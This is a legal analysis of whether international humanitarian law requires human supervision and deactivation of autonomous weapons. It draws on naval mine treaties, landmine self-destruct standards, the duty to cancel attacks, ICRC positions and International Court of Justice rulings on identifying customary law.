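### When the enemy uses the off switch

An enemy who can forge a weapon's abort command can stop the weapon with a radio transmitter. An army can make forgery difficult by programming the weapon to accept only messages that carry a cryptographic code, which nobody can produce without a secret key. The code has to be different for every message, or the enemy could record a genuine abort command and replay it later. The army also needs a way to cancel keys if the enemy captures a control station.

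If a munition stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can stop it by jamming the signal, without having to forge a command that carries the right authentication code. Stopping on lost contact looks like the safest default for civilians, but it is easy for an enemy to exploit, which gives armed forces a serious reason to prefer weapons that continue operating.

A false stop could cause a radar-seeking munition to fail its mission and perhaps be lost, but if it disabled a ship's gun as a missile approached, the crew could die. The gun can have a wired switch on board, so it does not need to receive an off command by radio. The security problem is worst for weapons that operate far from their users, which are also the hardest to stop by other means.

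Security measures take time too. Requiring two officers to enter codes before a munition will deactivate makes misuse less likely, but the supervisor in the example had only 4 seconds to spare. One compromise is to make it easy to abort a single engagement and harder to deactivate the weapon permanently. A forged abort would then delay the attack without disabling the weapon, although an enemy who could forge aborts repeatedly might protect a target until the munition ran out of fuel.

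The ICRC argues that users of an autonomous weapon have to understand how it will react to spoofing and other countermeasures in the circumstances of the attack. For deactivation, this means knowing what would stop the weapon and what would prevent it from stopping. A simple timer is easier to understand than a radio command, and it has no receiver for an enemy to jam unless it takes the time from a satellite. But a timer cannot respond to civilians approaching the target. Earlier treaties on weapons that escape control relied mainly on automatic mechanisms of this kind because mines and torpedoes had no radio link.

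### Mines and torpedoes at sea

In 1907, states adopted Hague Convention VIII on automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. They acknowledged in the preamble that they could not yet ban these mines, so they restricted their use instead. An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

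In the terms of the modern debate, the convention makes deactivation the default when control is lost. This default is not very strict for unanchored mines, since a mine in a two-knot current can drift 3.7 kilometres in an hour and remain dangerous the whole way.

The convention is weaker on anchored mines that stay in place. States at war must do their "utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time, which the text does not specify. If the mines are no longer "under surveillance", the state must instead announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. Each state must also do its utmost to remove its mines when the war ends. States whose mines did not yet meet the technical standard had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline.

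Timely deactivation depends heavily on knowing where the weapons are, as the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel showed. According to US officials cited in Just Security's *Mined and Blockaded*, Iran used small boats to lay mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The boats appeared to have worked in the dark, without mapping the mines, and in ways that let some drift. On 26 June, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, estimated that about 80 mines were in the strait's historic shipping lanes, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes* (2026). President Trump did not announce that the strait's international waters were clear of mines until 25 August, almost six months after the war began, according to a Reuters report carried by MarineLink (2026).

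The account of how Iran laid the mines comes from its enemy, and drifting alone would not breach the 1907 rule if the mines became harmless when they broke loose. Still, *Mined and Blockaded* argues that Iran could not fulfil its duty to make the mines harmless because it could not find them to collect them. A mine with a built-in time limit would have become safe without being found, though ships' captains would still have needed some reason to believe that the mechanism had worked.

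### Whether the 1907 rules bind every state

Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* says that specialists generally regard the rules of the 1907 Hague Convention VIII as customary law that binds all states, and it includes the rules on drifting and unanchored mines in its account of the law. *International Law on Naval Mines* (Plotnikov, 2025) argues that many writers have assumed this too easily. Only 28 states ratified the convention, and naval powers such as Russia and Spain never joined. Under Article 7, it applies only between its parties, and only if every state in the war is a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII* (Haines, 2014) notes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and that there has been little state practice since 1945, but concludes that it has influenced the customary law on sea mines.

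Article 7 limits the convention's effect as a treaty, but states can still accept the same rules as custom. The low number of parties is a stronger objection, because supporters of a customary rule have to find their evidence elsewhere.

International rulings only partly support treating the rules of Hague Convention VIII as customary law. In the *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice based the duty to warn ships on "certain general and well-recognized principles", not on the convention. *Mined and Blockaded* recounts that in 1986 the court found that the United States had broken customary law by failing to give notice of the mines it laid off Nicaragua. Both rulings concern warnings. According to Plotnikov, the court has never held that the convention as a whole is customary, so anyone relying on its rules about harmlessness cannot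 cite such a ruling.

Military manuals are somewhat more helpful. The convention mentions only contact mines, whereas many modern mines react to a ship's magnetic field or sound. Plotnikov compared the manuals of several states, including Britain, the United States and New Zealand, and found that they either extend the rules to both types or do not address the question. Plotnikov concludes that the convention reflects the principles of distinction and precautions, which are certainly customary, even if the convention itself may not be. This strongly supports a general duty not to let a lost mine go on threatening merchant ships, but it is less useful for establishing the exact limit of one hour, which nobody could deduce from a general principle.

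Plotnikov also applies the mine rules to an autonomous weapon. Suppose a state anchors a drone near an enemy coast and programs it to attack ships that match the profile of an enemy warship. Plotnikov argues that the state would have to remove the drone when the war ends, as it would a mine, because the drone would still be a threat. By the same reasoning, the drone should become harmless if it breaks loose, but an automatic mechanism would satisfy that duty. The mine rules do not require a person to watch the drone or be able to switch it off, so they support only part of what the ICRC and many states are asking for.

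### Landmines with a time limit

*Amended Protocol II* replaced vague commitments with numerical limits for some land mines. It does not cover anti-ship mines. Its strictest standard applies to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which artillery or aircraft scatter over an area. Manufacturers must design and build them so that no more than 10 percent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature. With both features combined, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

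These two limits determine how reliable the back-up has to be. If the mines that fail to self-destruct in the first 30 days do not do so later, then:

share still working after 120 days = share that fail to self-destruct × share of those in which the back-up also fails

Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in at most 1 percent of those mines. If only 500 fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in up to 2 percent.

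In the worst case the standard permits, 1,000 mines remain in the ground. Of these, 990 no longer work but still contain explosive, and someone who comes across a mine cannot see whether it is one of the 10 that still work. A manufacturer that finds a 1 percent failure rate when testing the back-up on new mines cannot assume the same rate in the field, because there the back-up has to work in mines whose first mechanism has already failed. A shared cause, such as a manufacturing defect or water damage, could disable both mechanisms.

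A 30-day limit would be useless for an autonomous munition that attacks within minutes, but the approach would transfer better than the numbers. An agreement on autonomous weapons could require a main mechanism and a back-up that fails for different reasons, and set a maximum failure rate for the two together. It would also need a suitable time limit for each type of weapon.

Under the protocol, an army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can use mines that meet the same standards for self-destruction and self-deactivation. Otherwise, it must put them in a marked area, keep civilians out with fencing or another barrier, have military personnel monitor the area, and clear the mines before leaving. An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is excused from these duties for as long as it cannot comply. The protocol treats human monitoring and automatic deactivation as alternatives, whereas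 the ICRC wants people to be able to both supervise an autonomous weapon and deactivate it. Monitoring a minefield also involves less than supervising a weapon in flight, since the soldiers keep civilians away from the mines but do not decide whether a particular mine should explode.

The rules for scattered anti-vehicle mines are looser. They require both a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and they set no maximum failure rate. States could also postpone compliance with the standards for anti-personnel mines for up to nine years for mines they had already produced, but in the meantime they had to limit the use of those mines and meet part of the standard.

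These exceptions make it hard to regard the numerical limits as customary law. A failure rate of one in 1,000 after 120 days, with a nine-year transition for old stocks, looks like a bargain between the states that joined, and there is no obvious reason why it should bind the others. According to Plotnikov, even the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which has more than 150 parties, is not customary. But the protocol also makes the more general demand that armies take all feasible precautions to protect civilians from mines, and the customary duty of precaution binds even states outside the protocol. That duty may well require a self-destruction mechanism in some cases, for instance when an army scatters mines near a village and has no prospect of returning to clear them.

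## What the existing law of war already requires

The customary duty of precaution, which may require an army to fit scattered mines with a self-destruction mechanism, applies to autonomous weapons too. If it already requires people to supervise these weapons and to be able to switch them off, nobody has to show that a separate customary rule on autonomous weapons has formed.

### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

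Most of the argument rests on Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, under which an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. Rule 19 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law is worded more cautiously and requires the parties to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack. The study is not itself binding, but Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, also treated the precautions in Article 57 as customary in *Out of the Loop* (2013), although the United States has not joined the protocol.

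For autonomous weapons, the argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.
2. An autonomous weapon may strike long after launch, when the facts have changed.
3. The attack is already under way during that time, so the duty applies.
4. It is feasible for someone to notice the change and stop the weapon.
5. Someone must therefore be in a position to do so.

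There is little dispute that the law sometimes requires attackers to stop an attack, or that facts can change after launch. It is less certain that the attack is under way while the weapon is still searching for a target, or that stopping it is feasible.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. If it begins only when the weapon selects a target, a munition circling over a valley has not yet begun an attack, and the people supervising it may have only seconds to cancel the attack once it starts. The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack and that it begins when a person activates the weapon. An officer who launches a munition on a 30-minute flight would then have up to 30 minutes to cancel the attack. In support, the ICRC points out that the CCW's landmine protocol applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

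The ICRC's other reason is harder to reconcile with a duty to supervise. The ICRC argues that people must make the legal assessments and can make them only before activation, because the weapon then selects and engages targets on its own. Taken literally, that would leave a supervisor with nothing to assess. The ICRC presumably means that the user's judgement at activation must cover every possible strike, and that a supervisor may still correct that judgement later.

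*The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities*, a book chapter that sets out the law on nuclear attacks as numbered rules, notes that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians covers military operations, a wider category than attacks. The chapter concludes that care is necessary at every stage of planning and carrying out an operation. The argument therefore does not depend entirely on when the attack begins. A launch crew that hears of refugees entering the valley cannot ignore the news just because the munition has not yet found a target.

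The duty to cancel begins only when a problem "becomes apparent". If nobody is watching, the problem may never become apparent, so the rule on its own would seem to reward attackers for not watching. The ICRC answers that attackers must also do everything feasible to obtain up-to-date information, before the launch and during the attack. Because this duty covers only what is feasible, it does not require a camera on every munition.

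### What "feasible" covers

The usual definition of "feasible" is what is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain adopted this definition in the statements it made on joining the protocol, reproduced in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack. Britain added that the duty binds only people with the "authority and practical possibility" to do so, which would protect a gunner who learns only after firing that the attack should be cancelled.

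The same reasoning could create a loophole for autonomous weapons. If a munition has no radio receiver, nobody can cancel its attack, so nobody breaches the duty by failing to cancel it. An army could avoid the duty by buying only such munitions.

The duty to take feasible precautions in choosing a weapon partly closes this loophole. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. For example, if a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the attacker may have to use one that leaves time to intervene and so reduces the harm to civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher, on the opposite side of the debate, reached nearly the same conclusion. In their view, an army may not use an autonomous weapon that it expects to cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, provided that the human-controlled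 weapon is readily available, is as likely to succeed and does not put its operator at significant risk.

Suppose an army has two versions of a radar-hunting munition, identical except that one has a radio link. The planners estimate a one-in-ten chance that four civilians will come close to the target after launch and die in the strike. Without supervision, the expected toll is 0.4 deaths per launch. If a supervisor would abort in time in three cases out of four, the link reduces this to 0.1. When both versions are available and equally likely to destroy the radar, the army must use the one with the link. If the enemy can trace the radio signal and shell the launch crew, the army may have good reason to use the other. If jamming would block every abort command, the expected toll is 0.4 either way, and the rule gives no reason to prefer the link.

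Supervision can also make things worse. Schmitt and Thurnher recall that in 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. If an army had good evidence that its supervisors introduced more errors than they corrected, the duty to minimise civilian harm would favour leaving them out. Under that duty, human involvement matters only as a means of reducing the expected harm to civilians.

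The rule on choosing weapons also covers only the weapons an army already has. If the army bought only the version without a link, it has no better version to choose. It may still have to call off the launch, because the ban on disproportionate attacks applies whatever weapons it has, but neither rule clearly requires it to buy a different one.

The ICRC goes further and says that autonomous weapons "need to be designed" so that a person can monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate them in time to cancel or suspend an attack when required. This extends a duty about conducting attacks to the design of weapons. There is a good reason to do so, because a state should not be able to escape a duty by arranging in advance to be unable to perform it. But the accepted definition of "feasible" refers to the circumstances at the time, and a design decision made five years earlier is hard to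 fit into that definition. The ICRC also makes an exception for weapons that nobody can stop, which must instead have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with self-deactivation as a back-up.

### Missiles that cannot be recalled

Armed forces have long used weapons that they cannot recall after firing. A "fire-and-forget" missile locks onto a target that the pilot has identified and then attacks it without further human involvement. If the duty to cancel or suspend an attack required every weapon to have an abort function, fire-and-forget missiles and artillery shells would be unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that attacks from beyond visual range are common and that nobody has seriously argued that the weapons used for them are unlawful in themselves.

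The word "feasible" explains part of this. The law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them when they decided to attack. *The Conduct of Nuclear Hostilities* discusses a submarine commander who fires a missile at coordinates chosen by others, with no live view of the target. The commander need only consider whether any available information suggests that the order is wrong. If none does, responsibility lies with the authority that approved the attack, which had to do everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers disagree about how the rules on precautions apply to nuclear weapons, so the example is not conclusive, but it would be odd if the law were stricter for a small munition.

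The missile comparison shows that a weapon without an abort function can be lawful. It does not show that an autonomous weapon without one is as safe to launch, because a pilot who fires a missile has chosen a particular target and has to judge only what might change there before impact. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge every place it might strike and every moment at which it might do so. If the chance of a relevant change is the same in every minute, then:

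chance that the judgement is out of date = 1 − (1 − chance of a change in one minute)^(number of minutes)

Suppose civilians have a 0.5 percent chance each minute of coming close to a roadside radar, and stay once they arrive. The chance that they are nearby when a weapon strikes is 0.5 percent for a missile that arrives after one minute and 14 percent for a munition that searches for 30 minutes before striking.

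A long flight can still carry little risk that the situation at the target will change. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the AGM-129A, a cruise missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. At 850 kilometres an hour, it would take nearly four hours to fly that far. If the target is a desert bunker and the chance of a change there is 0.01 percent a minute, the risk after four hours is only 2.4 percent. How quickly the situation can change may matter more than the length of the flight. The comparison with missiles therefore supports an unsupervised autonomous weapon only if all its possible targets are about as stable as the bunker.

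### Limits set before launch

Schmitt and Thurnher considered the commander's decision to launch the weapon the decisive moment. The commander has to know how the weapon will behave, what thresholds its programmers have set and how quickly conditions may change. They expected that in most cases nobody could adjust those settings after launch, so the commander's order might well be the last human decision. They acknowledged that the longer it has been since anyone programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable it generally is to use it. Settings based on people's daily movements, for example, become unreliable once those movements change.

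The ICRC replies that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves, and infers this from the continuing duty to cancel or suspend an attack. It says that built-in features such as a self-deactivation mechanism are not enough by themselves either.

That inference holds only when the attacker could feasibly do more than set limits in advance, because the customary duty is to do what is feasible. Radio may not reach a weapon deep under water, so users who confine it to a small area, a short time and the acoustic signature of a particular class of warship may have done all they can. But if an officer with a working link to a munition hears that refugees are entering the valley and does nothing because the munition already has a 30-minute limit, the limit is no defence. Schmitt and Thurnher would probably agree, since they foresaw that armies might adjust weapons remotely after reports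 of displaced civilians.

### Weapons whose effects nobody can limit

A duty of deactivation might also follow from the customary ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The ban covers weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective and weapons whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The standard example of the second kind is a contagious disease, which may infect soldiers first but then spreads to civilians. On this argument, an autonomous weapon that nobody can switch off is also unlawful because its users cannot limit its effects.

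A weapon can be limited without an off switch. For example, a munition with a 30-minute battery can attack only during those 30 minutes and within its range. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may be lawful against tanks in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. They compare such a weapon to the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. Firing them at cities was unlawful, but the missiles were not unlawful in themselves, because Iraq could have used them against troops in the open desert.

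Even Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose new restrictions, say that if a weapon cannot distinguish civilians, its users must be able to confine it to a particular area, either through its range and endurance or by programming it. They add that it must "arguably" have a time limit too, since few places are always free of civilians. Their position gives some support to requiring a built-in deactivation mechanism, but none to requiring a person to watch the weapon.

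The ICRC applies the ban more strictly than Schmitt and Thurnher do. It would require a weapon to be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances, whereas they require only that discriminate use be possible in at least one of the settings the weapon is meant for. If an army means to use a weapon in both deserts and cities but it works properly only in deserts, the ICRC's test would ban it. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's test, the weapon is lawful, but the army may not use it in cities.

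The ICRC also regards some autonomous weapons as likely to be indiscriminate because their users cannot predict what they will do. Its examples are systems whose machine learning changes how they work after activation and swarms whose collective behaviour nobody programmed. It says that using a weapon the user cannot understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing". An off switch might prevent a second wrong strike, but the user would still have had no sound basis for expecting the first to be lawful.

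### What a weapons review has to check

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Schmitt and Thurnher think customary law also requires states to review new weapons, though they acknowledge that others disagree. They find that states outside the protocol, such as the United States, need only review a weapon before using it, while parties must start the review when they study or develop the weapon.

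Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a legal review of a weapon generally does not have to consider proportionality or precautions, because both depend on the circumstances of a particular attack. They quote US Air Force guidance, under which the reviewer asks whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon, whether it would cause superfluous injury and whether its users can direct it at a military objective. A munition without an abort function could pass all three tests.

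This reading has some support in the drafting history of Article 36, since the negotiators did not want states to have to foresee every possible misuse. But the lack of an abort function is a permanent feature of the weapon rather than a misuse, and states can foresee at the design stage how it will affect every commander's ability to cancel an attack. The words "in some or all circumstances" allow a reviewer to approve such a munition only for use where there are no civilians, which would be more useful than a simple pass or fail.

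The ICRC believes that rigorous weapons reviews should already lead states to impose many of the limits it recommends, and it calls for a new review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. But it does not regard reviews as a substitute for internationally agreed limits. Each state reviews its own weapons, and a state that sees no duty to provide an abort function is unlikely to reject a weapon for lacking one.

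### The Martens clause

Where no specific rule applies, some campaigners invoke the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference to break a deadlock between great and lesser powers over the rights of occupying armies. The modern version, in Additional Protocol I, provides that where treaties do not cover a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles derived from established custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of ...".

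In a 2018 report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Human Rights Watch argued that this clause applies to weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Existing treaties cover these weapons only in general terms, and their drafters could not have foreseen them. Human Rights Watch held that using such weapons against people violates the principles of humanity, because a machine cannot feel compassion or appreciate the value of the life it takes. As evidence of public conscience, it cited opinion polls, open letters from experts and the 26 states that supported a ban by July 2018.

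Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the clause is a fail-safe for gaps in treaty law, and that there are hardly any here because treaties on particular weapons and the general rules on attacks apply to autonomous weapons as they do to others. They therefore consider it exceptionally unlikely that a future weapon would comply with the rest of the law but be unlawful under the clause.

The reply is persuasive on distinction and proportionality, because those rules plainly cover every attack. It is less persuasive as a general account of the Martens Clause. If general rules always counted as coverage, the clause could hardly ever apply to a new weapon, yet the International Court of Justice has called it "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology".

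Lawyers also disagree about what the clause does. Some see it only as a reminder that customary law continues to apply where no treaty covers the issue. Human Rights Watch objects that this reading makes the references to humanity and conscience redundant. Others treat those references as independent legal standards, so that a weapon that offends public conscience would be unlawful for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took the middle position that judges and governments should resolve doubts about existing rules in the way that best fits humanity and public conscience.

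Cassese's approach helps the case for supervision most, because the meaning of "feasible" is in real doubt. If it could mean feasible either with the weapon as built or with the weapon a state could reasonably have built, considerations of humanity favour the second reading. That would strengthen the ICRC's argument about design without making the Martens clause a source of new prohibitions. The ICRC does not make this argument in its position paper, where it excludes the clause from its analysis. Human Rights Watch itself concluded that states needed to adopt a treaty, which suggests it did not expect the clause to settle the matter alone.

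### Where the ICRC draws the line

The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 presents several duties as existing law. Users who activate an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. They must allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances and do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC also says, in this analysis of existing precautions, that weapons "need to be designed" for timely intervention and deactivation.

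The same demand then appears in the ICRC's list of rules that states still have to create. The ICRC says new rules must ensure "to the maximum extent feasible" that a user can effectively supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it where appropriate. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism. The list also includes the two bans the ICRC proposed in 2021, as well as a restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and a requirement that no civilians or civilian objects be present.

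The ICRC's proposed rules overlap with existing law at least partly by design. The ICRC describes its recommendations as grounded in existing law, but adds that this law "does not hold all the answers" and that states disagree about which limits follow from it. The new rules would "clarify, strengthen and build on" current protections. Citing the paper as proof that a general duty of supervision already exists therefore goes further than the ICRC does. Even the treaty rule it proposes has an exception where supervision is not feasible, and the wording of its 2021 position did not include that exception.

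Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that the existing restrictions on the use of weapons were "sufficiently robust to safeguard humanitarian values". They were arguing against a complete ban on autonomous weapons, so they did not directly address a narrower duty to supervise them. They also wrote when, in their words, no fully autonomous weapons had "even left the drawing board". By the ICRC's broader definition, armed forces already use autonomous weapons, and the ICRC worries that those forces are loosening the limits on where they use the weapons and against what targets.

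In practice, the two positions often lead to the same result. Both would forbid using a munition that cannot tell trucks carrying soldiers from trucks carrying refugees on a road where it could meet either. They differ over a radar-hunting munition used in a thinly populated area, if it has no link to its user but the manufacturer could have added one cheaply. Schmitt and Thurnher would ask whether the launch was reasonable and whether the army had a less harmful weapon readily available. The ICRC would also ask why nobody had designed the munition so that its user could stop it.

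This disagreement reflects a more general one about what the law of war regulates. In a SIPRI report also called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) found no general answer in the law to how much human involvement it requires. Some states and experts think the law regulates only effects, so an army may use any combination of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On this view, supervision is compulsory only when it prevents unlawful harm. Others think the law also requires people to make certain judgements themselves. That view is closer to the ICRC's, but it does not by itself establish a duty to supervise, because a commander can make those judgements before launch and not monitor the weapon afterwards.

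## How a rule of customary international law is identified

If the general rules on attacks do not require people to supervise every autonomous weapon, a more specific customary rule still might. Anyone who claims that a customary rule exists has to infer it from what states do and why they do it, because no legislature enacts such rules. The usual guide is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly created to codify and develop international law. The 16 conclusions are not binding, but they draw heavily on the judgments of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, and states widely support their approach.

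A rule of customary international law requires both a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law. Acceptance, or *opinio juris*, means that states believe the law requires or permits what they are doing. The Commission regards practice without acceptance as a non-binding usage, and acceptance without practice as "mere aspiration". A lawyer has to assess the evidence for each element separately, even when a single document helps to prove both. A court judgment, for example, can show what a state does and also give the legal reason for it.

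The Commission also allows some deduction, "with caution", when a possible rule operates against a background of more general customary rules. The argument that the duty of precaution implies a duty to supervise is one such deduction. Deduction can make such a rule more plausible, but it does not remove the need to look for practice and acceptance.

### What counts as practice

Practice includes both words and actions, and it can come from any branch of government. As examples, the International Law Commission lists laws, court decisions, diplomatic protests, conduct at conferences and military activity, including the deployment of particular weapons. It sets no general ranking among these forms. The conduct of companies, campaigners and armed groups does not count as practice. The ICRC's official statements don't either, though a government's response to them may.

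A state's conduct counts toward a customary rule only if other states know about it. If a navy keeps secret how its crews operate a ship's gun, that practice contributes nothing to custom until other governments learn of it. This makes it harder to establish a customary rule about how armed forces configure their weapons, since they seldom publish the settings.

Inaction counts as state practice only if it is deliberate. A state that could field an unsupervised autonomous weapon and decides not to may be contributing to a rule, but a state that has never used one because it owns no autonomous weapons is not.

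A state's practice can also be inconsistent, so the Commission wants it assessed as a whole. Italy argued before the International Court of Justice that states have no immunity for what their armed forces do in war. One decision of Greece's Supreme Court seemed to support this argument, but the Greek government had refused to enforce it, another Greek court had disagreed with it, and the Supreme Court itself later took a different position. The International Court concluded that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument.

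### How general the practice must be

In the leading case on identifying customary law, Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed of the North Sea's continental shelf with West Germany by equidistance, which means drawing a line whose every point is equally far from the two coasts. Article 6 of a 1958 convention required that method unless the states agreed otherwise or special circumstances justified another line. West Germany was not bound by the convention, so its neighbours argued that equidistance had become customary law.

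In *North Sea Continental Shelf*, the International Court of Justice (1969) held that a treaty rule can become custom within a short time only if state practice is "both extensive and virtually uniform" and shows that states generally recognise a legal obligation. That practice must include the practice of states whose interests the rule specially affects. The Court rejected the argument that the equidistance rule in the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf had become custom.

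The two neighbours relied on some 15 boundaries. More than half of the states involved were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they were presumably just applying the treaty. The Court found "not a shred of evidence" that the other states thought custom obliged them to use equidistance. Almost all the boundaries also ran between countries facing each other across water, whereas West Germany and its neighbours lay side by side on the same coast. Examples must be comparable to count, so the way a crew supervises a missile-defence gun at sea may be poor evidence of a rule for munitions that search for targets over land.

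The International Law Commission sets no minimum for how many states must follow a practice or for how long, although it rules out "instant custom". The practice does not have to be perfectly consistent, but there is no general rule if states simply do different things. In the 1951 *Fisheries* case, the International Court of Justice held that a ten-mile limit for closing off bays had not become a general rule, because some states used it and others used different limits.

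"Specially affected states" are those particularly involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule. The Commission warns that the term does not refer to a state's relative power. It gives the example of foreign investment, where responsibly identifying a customary rule requires looking at both the countries that export capital and the countries that receive it. This suggests that a rule on weapons should take account of the states that suffer attacks as well as those that carry them out. No single state can veto a rule, but a practice is hardly representative if most of the specially affected states act differently.

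### When states break the rule

States often use force unlawfully. If every violation counted against the rule, a customary ban on the use of force could never exist.

The International Court of Justice (1986) dealt with this problem in *Nicaragua*, a case Nicaragua brought against the United States for supporting the Contra rebels and mining its ports. The Court could not apply the UN Charter directly because of a condition the United States had attached to its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, so it had to identify the customary rules. It held that states' conduct need only be generally consistent with a rule, and that states should generally have treated contrary conduct as a breach of the rule rather than a sign of a new one. A state that defends its conduct by invoking an exception within the rule confirms the rule, even if the defence fails. For instance, the United States pleaded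 collective self-defence, which makes sense only if force is otherwise forbidden.

What states say after an incident therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a munition without a radio link kills civilians, and other governments protest that nobody could stop it. If the state that launched it replies that jamming made a link impossible, that supports a duty to keep the means to stop such weapons where feasible. If it replies that no such duty exists, that counts against the rule.

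This reasoning is harder to apply to a new rule. In *Nicaragua*, both sides accepted the ban on force, and the Court could treat it as well established. Even then, their agreement was not enough, and the Court still had to satisfy itself that practice confirmed the rule. When a rule is only beginning to form, there may not yet be a rule to breach, and contrary conduct may simply show that states are divided.

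### Law, habit and conviction

States do many things regularly without believing that the law requires them. The International Law Commission gives the example of rolling out red carpets for visiting presidents. It also distinguishes acceptance as law from political expediency and convenience. Moral conviction isn't enough either, so a government that refuses to buy unsupervised weapons solely because it finds them repugnant has not, by doing so, accepted a legal duty.

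The distinction can matter even when practice never varies. In the *Right of Passage* case of 1960, Portugal claimed a right to move troops and armed police across Indian territory to reach its enclaves, arguing that the British, and later India, had always given permission. The International Court of Justice held that needing permission each time showed there was no right.

A navy may keep a sailor beside an automatic gun to obey the law or only to avoid shooting down its own helicopters, and the practice alone does not show which. The clearest evidence would be a public statement by the government that customary law requires supervision. Practice that fits the rule perfectly can lose its effect if the state says at the time that no such rule exists. The Commission also considers practice more likely to reflect acceptance as law when it goes against a state's clear interests or entails significant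 costs.

When a state does something because a treaty obliges it to, its conduct does not show that it accepts a customary rule. The conduct of states outside the treaty is better evidence, because if they follow the same rule and give no other explanation, they may well regard it as law.

Silence can also be evidence of acceptance, but only under two conditions. The circumstances must have called for a reaction, usually because the practice harmed the silent state's interests or rights. The state must also have been in a position to react, meaning that it knew or must have known about the practice and had the time and ability to respond. Few governments can tell from news footage whether someone was supervising a drone when it struck, so their silence about a strike is weak evidence of what they think the law requires.

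### Resolutions adopted against opposition

In its 1996 *Advisory Opinion on the Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the International Court of Justice answered the General Assembly's question whether such threat or use was ever lawful. States that considered nuclear weapons illegal pointed out that nobody had used one since 1945. Others replied that they had always reserved the right to use them in self-defence and that the need had fortunately not arisen. The Court found states "profoundly divided" over what this non-use meant, so it could not find that they accepted a prohibition as law.

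The Court then considered a series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. It acknowledged that resolutions can be evidence of acceptance, depending on their content and the conditions of their adoption. But several of these had drawn substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions, so the Court found that they did not establish acceptance of a prohibition. The Assembly was also asking states every year to conclude a convention banning the use of nuclear weapons, which the Court saw as evidence that a very large part of the international community wanted a specific ban. It concluded that tension between the "nascent" acceptance of a prohibition and the continuing practice of deterrence was hampering the emergence of a customary rule.

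Supporters of the resolutions argued that the Assembly was merely applying existing customary law to one kind of weapon, and that the negative votes could not abolish law the resolutions only restated. The Court instead inferred that no specific ban existed. If one had, the Assembly could have cited it and would not have needed to work out how general rules applied to nuclear weapons.

That inference is questionable, because people also explain the basis of existing rules, particularly when others deny them. Still, the opinion is a serious obstacle for anyone who relies on a resolution that derives a specific duty from general principles. Even if no specific rule is proven, however, states remain bound by the general ones. After finding no customary ban, the Court then considered whether humanitarian law made the use of nuclear weapons unlawful.

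Ten years earlier, in *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice had given much more weight to a General Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states. It held that consenting to the text could amount to accepting the rules it declared, though such acceptance must be inferred "with all due caution". The declaration's wording helps to explain the difference, since it stated that every state "has the duty" to refrain from the threat or use of force. The Court also had other evidence that states regarded the ban as law, whereas the nuclear resolutions faced open opposition and conflicting state practice.

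### Treaties, drafts and consensus texts

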